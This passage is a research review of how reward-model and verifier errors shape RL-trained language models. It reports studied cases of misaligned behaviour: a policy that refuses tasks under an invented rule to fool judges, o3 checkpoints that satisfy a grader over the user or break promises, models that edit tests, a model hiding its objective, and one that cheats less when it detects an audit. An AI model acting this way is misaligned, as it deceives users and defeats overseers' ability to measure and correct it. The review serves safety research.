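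They then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy for 150 steps against each checker. Its true reward before this training was 0.731. Where the table shows two final values, they come from two runs:

| Checker | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | 0.504 | 0.714 |
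| 5% misreading | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| 15% misreading | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| 30% misreading | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Similar features merged | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| One rule missing | 0.023 to 0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| LLM judge | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The sufficiency and recall checkers both gave credit too easily, and training against them led the policy to pad its output. In the first sufficiency run, the checker's score reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy went from citing about six features to seven or eight.

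Learning stalled under the outcome-only checker. Almost every explanation named the right decision, so all the answers in a group earned the same score, and 137 of the 150 steps gave no signal. Random misreading weakened the signal. A 15% error rate per feature corrupts about 80% of explanations (1 − 0.85^10 ≈ 0.80), and true reward ended below its starting point. The checkers that merged features or lacked a rule gave wrong scores but mostly ranked explanations correctly, and they did little or no harm. The LLM judge also did little or no harm, although Arunkumar and colleagues had informally expected the policy to hack it.

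### Does the sign of the gap matter?

Arunkumar and colleagues sum up the damage, meaning the true reward lost relative to training on the exact checker, as

damage ≈ β · s · u

where s is the selection error, measured again on the kind of rules used in training, and u is the share of steps in which scores within a group differ. The fitted β was 1.81 for optimistic checkers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. With s = 0.2 and u = 0.6, the predicted loss is 0.22 for an optimistic checker and 0.09 for a pessimistic one.

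The raw results look less one-sided. In the first audit, the recall checker and the checker with 15% misreading had nearly the same selection error, and the pessimistic checker with misreading left the policy slightly worse off. The asymmetry appears only after adjusting for u, because the recall checker gave a usable signal in just half of its steps and so did similar damage with half as many effective updates.

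The sign of the gap can't be the cause by itself, either, because adding a constant to every score could reverse it without affecting training. The harm comes from giving some answers too much credit relative to others when the policy can readily produce more of the over-credited ones. In these experiments, a positive gap accompanied that problem. The audit could detect it because some of the prewritten explanations were padded. Without those, the sufficiency checker would probably have looked much safer.

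The main pattern held when Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the work in different software, with two models and several training set-ups. The sufficiency checker did damage in all ten repeat runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. The policy inflated its citations every time. Optimistic checkers again had the larger β, but the interval for the ratio ran from 1.0 to 10.5.

The size of the damage did not replicate. It averaged 0.218 in the original runs but ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 in the repeats. Differences in adapter size, numerical precision and training length didn't account for this. A better starting policy did make one model more vulnerable. It lost 0.017 when its initial score was 0.672 and 0.087 when its initial score was 0.764. One repeat run with the outcome-only checker lost 0.094, about as much as the sufficiency runs, so a stalled policy can also drift.

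### Random errors

Other experiments seem to show that grading errors are fairly harmless. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short Python programs and randomly corrupted the test results. In their main runs, they sometimes inverted the results for all answers to a prompt. When they did this up to 20% of the time, the late validation score stayed within a point of the 0.890 reached without errors. At 30%, it was two points lower, though the intervals allow larger drops.

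Inverting a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage in it, so if groups are inverted with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the correct one. At p = 0.3, it keeps the correct sign and 40% of its size, which explains much of this tolerance. Independent errors on single tests did more damage, lowering the best score from 0.900 to 0.854 at a rate of only 10%.

In both cases Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time, so no feature of an answer could reliably earn undeserved credit. When they used real models as judges, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. "Good enough" therefore describes a judge with random errors much better than it describes an arbitrary cheap judge.

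For random errors, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) argues that the outcome depends on

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

Learning slows when J is positive, stops when J is zero, and reverses when J is negative. At equal J, the paper finds that false positives often do more damage than false negatives. Gupta and Joshi cite its results for J = 0.3, where a code-writing policy scored 20.8 without grading errors, 16.0 when most errors were false negatives, and 14.6 when most were false positives.

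Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, reached the opposite conclusion on grade-school mathematics. They fitted this formula to 108 runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy:

accuracy = 0.508 + 0.565x − 0.936x² + 0.577p − 1.052p² − 1.978xp + 0.0344 · log₂ n

Here x is the false-positive rate, p the false-negative rate and n the number of answers per prompt. The formula's value is highest with no false negatives and about 30% false positives, so they conclude that false negatives always hurt while some false positives help. But with x set to zero, the formula shows that false negatives can help too, by up to 7.9 points at p = 0.27, compared with 8.5 for false positives alone. In the formula for their 0.5-billion-parameter policy, a 50% false-positive rate causes a larger loss than a 50% false-negative rate, 14 points against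 10. With one run per setting, this is weak evidence that either kind of error is worse.

Some of the disagreement could also come from how often the policy is right. Suppose GRPO samples eight answers per prompt and 10% of the policy's answers are correct. With a 40% false-negative rate and no false positives, correct answers average an advantage about 1.5 higher than wrong ones. With a 40% false-positive rate and no false negatives, the difference is about 1.1, because undeserved rewards widen the spread of rewards that GRPO divides by. If 90% of answers are correct, the two figures swap. So false positives should harm training more than false negatives on hard tasks, and less on easy ones. This fits the direction of both sets of results, since the code-writing policy solved about a fifth of its problems and the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics policy solved more than half. Nobody has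 tested this explanation directly.

### Errors a policy can learn to trigger

Whether a checker wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects answers matters much more when its errors depend on what the answer contains. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models to add and subtract decimals with a checker that made deliberate mistakes. In one test it rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. Both models still learned, Qwen3 by switching to Chinese and OLMo 3 by adding repetitive English words that confused the language detector. A model can often avoid systematic false negatives and keep improving, unless the checker rejects everything in some domain.

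False positives were worse. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. Answers that began with "Certainly" still did the arithmetic, while answers with "python" included code with invented output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by the average advantage that answers with the trigger word would get from a correct checker. Trigger words led to collapse when they were common at the start of training and this average was negative.

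A checker's overall error rate did not predict how well the trained model would perform. One checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one on either side. A version that accepted them on only one side made fewer errors but produced a worse model, perhaps because it pushed the model to overshoot or undershoot consistently.

A lenient checker isn't always exploitable, though. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on programming problems with ordinary tests that let some wrong programs pass, and trained another copy with much more thorough tests. The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points, and about half of the extra rewards went to programs that were actually wrong. Yet after 400 steps, the two models' scores on held-out problems differed by only 0.20 points, with an upper bound of 0.75 on the difference.

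The share of undeserved rewards also didn't grow during training, probably because each wrong program fitted only its own problem. LLM judges are a particular concern because many of their errors reward something the policy can repeat, such as padding an explanation, which works on every prompt.

Occasional access to an exact checker can limit the damage. Egashira and colleagues found that when they used one every tenth step, training that would otherwise have plateaued was in most cases only delayed. To prevent collapse, they had to use it every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept the trigger and combined it with correct arithmetic.

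Some outside information of this kind is necessary. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the training record alone can't reveal which accepted answers are wrong, because every prompt, score and update would be the same if a different subset of them were wrong. Their correction relies on auditing some of the accepted answers to establish whether they are correct.

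## Judges that reason before they score

Auditing accepted answers takes an expert or an answer key, and most requests to a chatbot have no answer key. A developer could instead look for a judge that makes fewer exploitable mistakes. One candidate is a judge that writes out its reasoning before it gives a score. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared small Qwen3 judges with and without reasoning on RewardBench and concluded that the reasoning judges were better. But a fixed test doesn't show what happens when a policy trains against such a judge. In March 2026, Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale reported an experiment that trained policies against reasoning judges.

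### Judges trained to imitate a stronger one

Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as their gold standard, the same model that Scale AI had used as its strong rubric grader. It scored answers from 0 to 9, which produced about 164,000 examples for training smaller judges. They built these judges from Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

The non-reasoning judges learned to output the gold standard's score directly. The reasoning judges, which had at most 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the gold standard's written reasoning as well as its score, a step called distillation. GRPO then rewarded them for scoring close to it:

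reward = 1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

where s is the gold standard's score and ŝ the judge's. A judge that gives a 5 where the gold standard gives a 7 earns 0.95. The GRPO stage mostly taught the judges to finish their replies in the right format, which they had failed to do 5% to 10% of the time.

Liu and colleagues then trained three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. The judges' instructions already required a very poor mark for any answer written to manipulate the score, because early trials had produced such answers.

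Every policy exploited its non-reasoning judge. Most reached that judge's maximum score of 9, while their gold score rose for a time and then collapsed. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the collapse, but even the 14B judge didn't prevent it. Adding a KL penalty didn't help at any of four strengths.

With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Policies trained against the 1.7B reasoning judge peaked higher than those trained against the non-reasoning 1.7B judge, but they still declined afterwards.

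### How a policy earned its high gold score

The sudden improvement came from a single strategy, which Liu and colleagues found throughout the 100 outputs they read from the Llama policy trained against the 4B reasoning judge. The policy refused the request, cited an invented rule that forbade it, and praised its own refusal. When a user asked for a short essay on good habits, gpt-oss-120b, the gold-standard judge, gave the refusal a 9. The researchers rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times, adding rules aimed at this pattern, but it still didn't detect the deception.

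The same policy also did well on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model. On creative writing it scored 89.6%, just above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). On the benchmark's hard prompts, which use a different baseline, it scored 39.1%, about the same as Qwen3-32B. Arena-Hard uses different prompts from the training set and comparisons instead of scores, so the strategy wasn't tied to one set of grading instructions.

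The result may still be specific to one developer's models, because OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b. Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 over Gemini 2.5, Arena-Hard's other default judge, because GPT-4.1's results are easier to reproduce. The two Qwen policies also didn't match the Llama policy on Arena-Hard, which they attribute to differences between the starting models.

### Why agreement with the gold standard proves so little

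A judge's error has two parts. If J is the judge's score, G the gold standard's score and Q the answer's true quality, then

J − Q = (J − G) + (G − Q)

Training a judge to imitate the gold standard shrinks J − G but not G − Q, the gold standard's own errors. An evaluation with the gold standard can reveal only the errors in J − G.

If a small judge copied the gold standard perfectly, then by the covariance rule light training would change the average gold score by about β · Var(G), which can't be negative. Stronger training would raise the score further, so it would never fall, however bad the answers became. True quality would change by about β · Cov(G, Q), which is negative if answers with higher gold scores tend to be worse.

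For example, suppose the small judge and the gold standard give every answer the same score. They give a 6 to the 99% of a policy's answers that deserve a 6, and a 9 to the 1% that use a trick and deserve a 0. Ideal training at β = 1 raises the share of answers that use the trick to about 17%. The average gold score rises from 6.03 to 6.51, while average quality falls from 5.94 to 4.99.

The small judge could inherit this weakness without having seen the trick. Its training examples were ordinary answers from a range of models. In the judgement that Liu and colleagues print, gpt-oss-120b treats the invented rule as real and checks whether the refusal complies with it. A judge trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning on thousands of answers may have learned to defer to any rule it sees in the same way. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but it fits their results without distillation.

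### What made the difference

The table ranks the judges by their agreement with the gold standard on a fixed test set. The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold score of its policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | Collapsed |
| 8B, distilled reasoning, high effort | 0.893 | Kept rising |
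| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Collapsed |
| 8B, distilled reasoning, medium effort | 0.860 | Better than low effort, worse than high |
| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 0.860 | Collapsed |
| 4B, distilled reasoning, high effort | 0.859 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning without distillation | 0.851 | Collapsed |
| 8B, distilled reasoning, low effort | 0.799 | Collapsed |

The policies exploited the judge with the highest agreement. Its rubrics are lists of criteria, one for each request, written by gpt-oss-120b. The rubrics raised an untrained 14B judge's agreement from 0.417 to 0.609, but added only 0.019 after the judge was fine-tuned, and they didn't stop the collapse.

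Distillation raised the 4B judge's agreement with the gold standard by less than 0.01, yet it completely changed the outcome of training against it. This is probably because the test set contains ordinary answers, on which all the fine-tuned judges do well, while a policy late in training writes answers unlike these. On such answers, a judge that has learned only the scores can disagree sharply with the gold standard, whereas one that has also learned the reasoning seems to keep agreeing. Distillation therefore made the small judge copy the gold standard more closely, including its errors.

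An unmodified Qwen3-4B, which lacked this training, produced only limited gains in gold score even though it reasoned before scoring. The amount of reasoning also mattered. The judge trained on high-effort reasoning held up best, while policies exploited the low-effort judge most severely. The low-, medium- and high-effort judges wrote about 43, 200 and 982 tokens per judgement. The high-effort judge therefore wrote about 23 times as much as the low-effort one, which offsets much of the compute saved by using a small judge.

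The pattern was the same when 8B judges compared answers in pairs and each answer's reward was the share of the other answers in its group that it beat. The reasoning judge agreed with the gold standard on 94.8% of test pairs, and the non-reasoning judge on 90.0%. Again, only the policy trained against the reasoning judge kept a high gold score. This Llama policy also relied on deception. It scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts and 86.2% on its hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. Training with pairwise judges took about six times as long, because a group of eight answers contains 28 pairs.

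### Other experiments on reasoning judges

The closest thing to a replication seems to contradict these results. Raychev and colleagues also trained Qwen3 judges to imitate a larger judge, for creative writing. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on a fixed test more often than the judges that answered directly. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, training against the direct judge produced the policy with the higher peak gold rating. The direct judges' average advantage across all eight was 126 Elo points.

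The difference between the gold judges reconciles the two findings. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge answered directly, so it had no reasoning to distil. They trained their reasoning judges on verdicts alone, much as Liu and colleagues trained the reasoning judges that failed. In both experiments, the judges that did best under the gold judge were trained to produce the same kind of output as the gold judge.

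Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that part of the direct judges' lead may come from preferences they share with the gold judge. A different, much larger Qwen3 model compared the two kinds of policy on 80 prompts and preferred the direct judges' policy on 42, close to an even split. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the direct judge's policy began with the same line.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges reached correct verdicts for the wrong reasons, using Gemini 3 Pro to compare each judge's explanation with a reference explanation. Training a Qwen3-14B judge on verdicts alone raised its accuracy on one set of human preferences from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%. That share fell to 29.2% when training rewarded the judge only if its reasons also passed a check.

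An 8B policy averaged 53.9 over eight benchmarks before training, 59.4 after training against the judge trained on verdicts alone, and 61.7 after training against the judge with checked reasons. Most of this improvement may not be real, because the average rose only on the three benchmarks that language models grade, which include Arena-Hard. On the other five, which programs can grade, the average fell from 57.8 to 55.8 with verdicts alone and to 57.0 with checked reasons. Better reasons therefore limited the damage to the policy's other skills.

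The checker can also pass on its own flaws. To save money, Lai and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to check the reasons during training. When that model judged the same human preferences itself, 37.9% of its correct verdicts rested on the wrong reasons, according to Gemini. Gemini also wrote the reference explanations, so some of these cases may be legitimate differences of opinion.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar benefit from supervising a judge's reasons, including a 7% gain for the policy on Arena-Hard's creative writing test. But Liu and colleagues' policy scored nearly 90% on that test by refusing to write, so a higher score is weak evidence of better writing until someone reads the answers.

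### Answers that fool several judges

Liu and colleagues suggest combining several judges as one possible defence. This works only as far as the judges make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine frontier models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and found that the panel provided only about two independent votes' worth of information. For n equally correlated votes, the standard formula is

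effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

so two effective votes from nine judges correspond to a correlation ρ of about 0.44. The best single judge did as well as the whole panel or better.

Choosing judges from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, but also when they are more accurate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider.

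These panels judged ordinary text. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured what happens after a policy has trained against one judge. Qwen3-4B answered grade-school mathematics problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20%. The same model then judged the answers without a key, and DPO made the accepted ones more likely. Its acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed flat. Zhou then showed the answers to judges that had played no part in the training:

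| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (used in training) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The carry-over was strong for Gemma and the larger Qwen judges and weaker for Llama. Shared errors explain only part of the last row. If the three judges had erred independently after training, they would still all have accepted about 47% of the wrong answers, because each had become easy to fool on its own. Using the three-judge panel as the training reward gave worse results. A 14B judge outside the panel then accepted 85% of the wrong answers, and accuracy still didn't improve.

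Telling the judge to work through the problem again before deciding left Qwen3-4B accepting 71.9% of the wrong answers. But when it had to write down its own final answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2%. Zhou's explanation is that a judge who has already seen a plausible solution tends to reproduce it. A judge that reaches its answer independently and accepts only exact matches can pass a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so

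false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy

with accuracy measured on the problems the policy gets wrong. Qwen3-4B could solve about 93% of the problems when it reasoned for itself, which puts the limit near 7%. When Zhou used this kind of judge as the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, though the policy's accuracy stayed flat.

The method needs a judge that can do the task. Zhou also had judges pick the best of 16 programs and measured how far their acceptance rate exceeded the share that passed hidden tests. When judges committed to their own solution first, the excess fell from 38 to 23 percentage points for an 8B judge but rose from 59 to 64 for a 1.7B judge, whose solutions were mostly wrong.

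It also needs an answer that a program can match exactly, and essays and advice don't have one. Arena-Hard's instructions for hard prompts already require the judge to write its own answer before it compares the others. GPT-4.1 followed those instructions when it scored Liu and colleagues' deceptive policy at 86.2%.

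## Policies that learn what their grader rewards

Exposure predicts which flaw a policy will exploit first when the policy finds the rewarded kind of answer by chance. A capable policy may also infer what the grader probably rewards, either from text about graders and their biases in its pretraining data or from a grading script among the files it works with. If it then writes that kind of answer, a trick it almost never used before could quickly become common.

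*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) includes transcripts of this kind from checkpoints (versions saved during training) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In one, the user asked for an odd number, but a block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model satisfied the grader instead of the user. In another, the model added unrelated string-parsing code because a hidden grading script checked for it. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, hand-picked these examples. But on tests designed to reveal such behaviour, two o3 checkpoints took a final action aimed at satisfying the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts.

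### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

A policy hacks its reward when it earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. It is reward-seeking if it has some internal picture of its grader and acts on what it expects the grader to reward. Meinke (2026) points out in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that either can occur without the other. In one racing game, a policy steering a boat learned to circle and hit targets for points instead of finishing the race. This was reward hacking, but the policy had no concept of reward. A model that notices it could hard-code the outputs a test expects, and holds back only because it thinks a grader would catch it, is reward-seeking but doesn't hack. A model that hard-codes the outputs because it expects the grader to reward this is both reward-seeking and reward hacking.

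Ordinary reinforcement can explain the goblins and the worthless answers in Lyu and colleagues' runs without any reward-seeking.

The definition doesn't specify a motive. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes a classic reward-seeker, which wants a high reward on the current task, from related types, such as a model that wants developers to deploy it. This difference hardly affects predictions about amplification while a grader is present, because both kinds of model have a reason to write what they expect the grader to reward.

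### Two copies with opposite beliefs

A policy that aims for a high score from its grader behaves the same as one that aims to do what the developers intend whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues change what a model believes about its grader and measure how much its behaviour changes to match.

They fine-tune the model on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. Half describe what the grader rewards, and half describe the opposite preference of some other party. A second copy of the model gets documents with the two preferences swapped. One copy might learn that the grader rewards double quotation marks in Python code while users prefer single ones, and the other copy learns the reverse. The documents never describe how AI models behave, since a model could simply imitate that. The measure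 is

gap = R(grader prefers f, other party opposes f) − R(grader opposes f, other party prefers f)

where R is the share of answers with feature f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. To average over features with different starting rates, the researchers replace each R with its log-odds.

In early trials, the researchers changed the model's beliefs about only one party, which didn't work. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style. Giving the two parties opposite preferences removes the ambiguity about what each one wants. Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but a model may disbelieve them or recognise a test. When the researchers tried this with GPT-5.5, it treated the conflict as a test and submitted the code that users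 preferred.

To check the method, researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. The measure identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of coding tasks. The unmodified model already leaned that way, so this training may have been too weak to reverse it.

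### How o3 changed during reinforcement learning

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, from early to late in a reinforcement learning run for o3's capabilities, without safety training. They compared the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. The features were three style choices with no right answer: which quotation marks to use, whether to write compact list expressions or explicit loops, and whether to catch errors or let the program fail. Testing every pair of parties on every feature in both directions took 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint.

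Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party the grader was paired with. The gaps among users, leadership and the law changed comparatively little. The growth was clearest on short Python problems and on a task that involves a promise. It was smaller on two of the other sets, and the evidence was mixed for some pairings.

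The researchers examined several other explanations, including that later checkpoints absorb the documents better, or that they reason for longer and so recall the documents more often. They found none sufficient. The small changes in the other gaps are not enough on their own to rule out these two explanations, because a model with no preference between users and leadership would show no gap however well it had absorbed the documents.

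The promise task gives a more worrying example. To finish a programming job, the model needs a tool that it can unlock only by promising a supervisor never to use it. This time the documents set honesty against finishing the task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
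|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint already broke its promise nearly as often before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to deceive. Learning that the grader rewards honesty almost eliminated this existing habit, although the same documents said the leadership wanted the task finished. A similar difference appeared when the task was to file a regulatory report and only false figures would avoid a penalty.

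These results all come from one training run and from checkpoints that had no safety training. Each rate comes from a single fine-tuned copy. When the researchers repeated one setting five times with a smaller model and an earlier recipe, the final rates differed by only four percentage points, but the five sets of documents overlapped heavily.

A further test used versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, supplied by Redwood Research, that had learned to edit test files through reinforcement learning on programming problems. On short Python problems, with list expressions as the feature, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for the version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat and 33 for the unmodified model. For Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 15 and 2 points. The documents never mentioned test files, so training that rewarded editing them had apparently made the models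 more responsive to graders in general.

### The attempt on Olmo 3

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports that an attempt to replicate the o3 result in Olmo 3, made during a course on AI safety research, did not find the effect. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program, such as a set of tests, checks the answers. Olmo 3 suits the question because its developers published checkpoints from before and after RLVR.

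The two experiments differ in several ways that could matter. Højmark and colleagues followed a frontier company's model through four points of one run, while vigji compared Olmo, a smaller project's open model, before and after RLVR. Olmo also goes through DPO on preference pairs before RLVR. The kind of reward is a less obvious explanation. According to *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code*, Olmo's coding reward came from running test cases. Redwood Research's two cheating models were also rewarded this way, but they could edit the tests, and learning to cheat may have affected them more than the tests themselves.

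Olmo does seem to become more aware of being tested as RLVR continues. The interpretability company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute found that about three extra weeks of RLVR roughly doubled how often a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model mentioned that it might be under evaluation. A follow-up, *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, found that these mentions increased during supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply during DPO and increased again during RLVR. This is compatible with the null result, because a model can recognize a test without adapting to the grader's preferences.

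The null result could also come from the method. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively before they got reliable results, and they warn that finding no effect in a new model may only mean the set-up was poor. Models sometimes recalled the invented facts when asked directly but failed to use them on a task. The effect also varies a lot between models, and one as small as Kimi's would be easy to miss. For now, the evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking comes from one company's model, and the one known attempt to reproduce the result elsewhere failed.

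### Biases a model had only read about

The models in these experiments already used the coding styles in question. An earlier experiment tested whether a model would exploit stranger preferences that no training example had rewarded. In 2025, Anthropic ran an auditing game in which four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective of exploiting the biases of reward models. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and released it in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

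The researchers first fine-tuned Llama on invented documents about 52 supposed biases, such as favouring film recommendations, unnecessary decimal places and telling users to vote. They then sampled several answers to each prompt, counted the biases each answer exploited, and used DPO to favour the answers with the highest counts. This stage trained the model to exploit 46 biases. They held out five others by removing every example in which one of them applied or appeared.

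DPO made the model exploit both the trained and held-out biases more often. Sheshadri and colleagues measured this on five biases of each kind, with 100 prompts per bias. When they instead fine-tuned the model to imitate the high-scoring answers, the increase did not extend to the held-out biases. The model may have learned more about what high-scoring answers had in common by learning which of two answers scores higher, but the experiment didn't test why the methods differed.

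After a further round of DPO taught the model to hide its objective, it almost never admitted to exploiting reward models, even under persistent automated questioning, but it exploited the biases as much as before. The researchers also found a feature in the model's internal activity that was active both when the model exploited quite different biases and when it read the documents describing them. This suggests the model had linked these behaviors to what it had read about reward models.

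The exposure formula can't explain the held-out biases, because no training pair rewarded them. But the researchers had made the general rule unusually easy to learn. They used special instructions and pre-written openings to get answers that exploited many biases, and the score rewarded 46 of them at once. Those 46 shared only one thing, which was that the documents attributed them to reward models. A real judge has a few strong biases mixed in with sensible preferences, so its scores would be much weaker evidence of such a rule.

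EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a related result in programming. The lab built programming problems whose checking programs contained 26 kinds of flaw, and put hints in the problem descriptions from which a model could in principle deduce the flaw. After fine-tuning, gpt-oss models exploited held-out flaws significantly more often, whether or not the prompt asked them to cheat.

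### Consequences for predicting amplification

A policy may therefore still learn to exploit a bias that it rarely triggers by chance. Suppose a policy thinks about its grader in 5% of its answers, and in half of those it guesses a trick that the judge accepts 60% of the time. With 256 answers per step, the exposure is 256 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 3.8. That is twice the lowest exposure at which a flaw took off in Lyu and colleagues' main runs, even if the policy would never have written the trick without thinking about its grader.

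The policy still has to predict the judge's preferences correctly. It could easily predict that a judge favours long answers, cited sources or agreement with the user, because people have written a great deal about these biases. It has little basis for predicting a preference for three spaces between words. Reward-seeking would therefore probably amplify well-known flaws more than obscure ones of equal size. It could also improve a policy's behaviour if the policy expects a strict grader, as the late o3 checkpoint did when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

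Reward-seeking could also make measurements taken before training less reliable. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) told Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that a task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The model then took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of attempts, down from 34%, while Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work tentative. If a policy cheats less when it recognises an audit, the audit will underestimate how often it would cheat in training.

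No one knows how often policies reach flaws this way in ordinary training. Højmark and colleagues cite two Anthropic findings that come closest to answering this. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. Suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of graders changed its behaviour and lowered its reward during training. Some of its reward therefore depended on that representation, but the finding doesn't show whether the model used it to exploit grading mistakes or to meet legitimate requirements.

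Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. This method could help separate the two routes. A direct test would use a judge with a flaw that the policy can deduce but almost never triggers by chance. One copy of the policy would train with the information needed to deduce the flaw, and another would train without it. Comparing how soon each copy exploits the flaw would show how much the reasoning contributes.

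## How quirks pass between models through training data

How far a judge can amplify a quirk depends strongly on how often the policy shows it before training. Much of that starting rate comes from other models, because developers routinely train on text that another model wrote, ranked or filtered. Judges can pick up quirks in the same way.

In supervised fine-tuning, a student model learns to make its teacher's text as probable as possible. With unlimited data, it does best by matching the teacher's probabilities exactly, so if 2% of the teacher's answers end with a compliment, 2% of the student's will too, however long training lasts. Reinforcement learning can make such a habit more frequent. In the earlier example, a one-point bonus for compliments raised the rate from 2% to 29% at β = 3.

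Filtering combines the two. Suppose a judge picks the best of 16 teacher answers and always prefers answers that contain a compliment. About 28% of the selected answers then contain one, and a student trained to imitate them learns that higher rate. Selecting from the student's answers in the same way would push the rate above 99%. The goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data similarly came from answers that a reward had already shaped.

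### When a strong student copies a weak supervisor

Real students copy imperfectly, which can help if the teacher makes mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling. Their measure is

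performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where each term is an accuracy. With a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling of 90%, a student at 75% recovers half the gap. A perfect imitator would recover nothing.

On 22 language classification tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half. But when predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, as a reward model does, students usually recovered only about a tenth. A developer who uses a small judge to label comparisons for a larger reward model may therefore gain little from the larger size.

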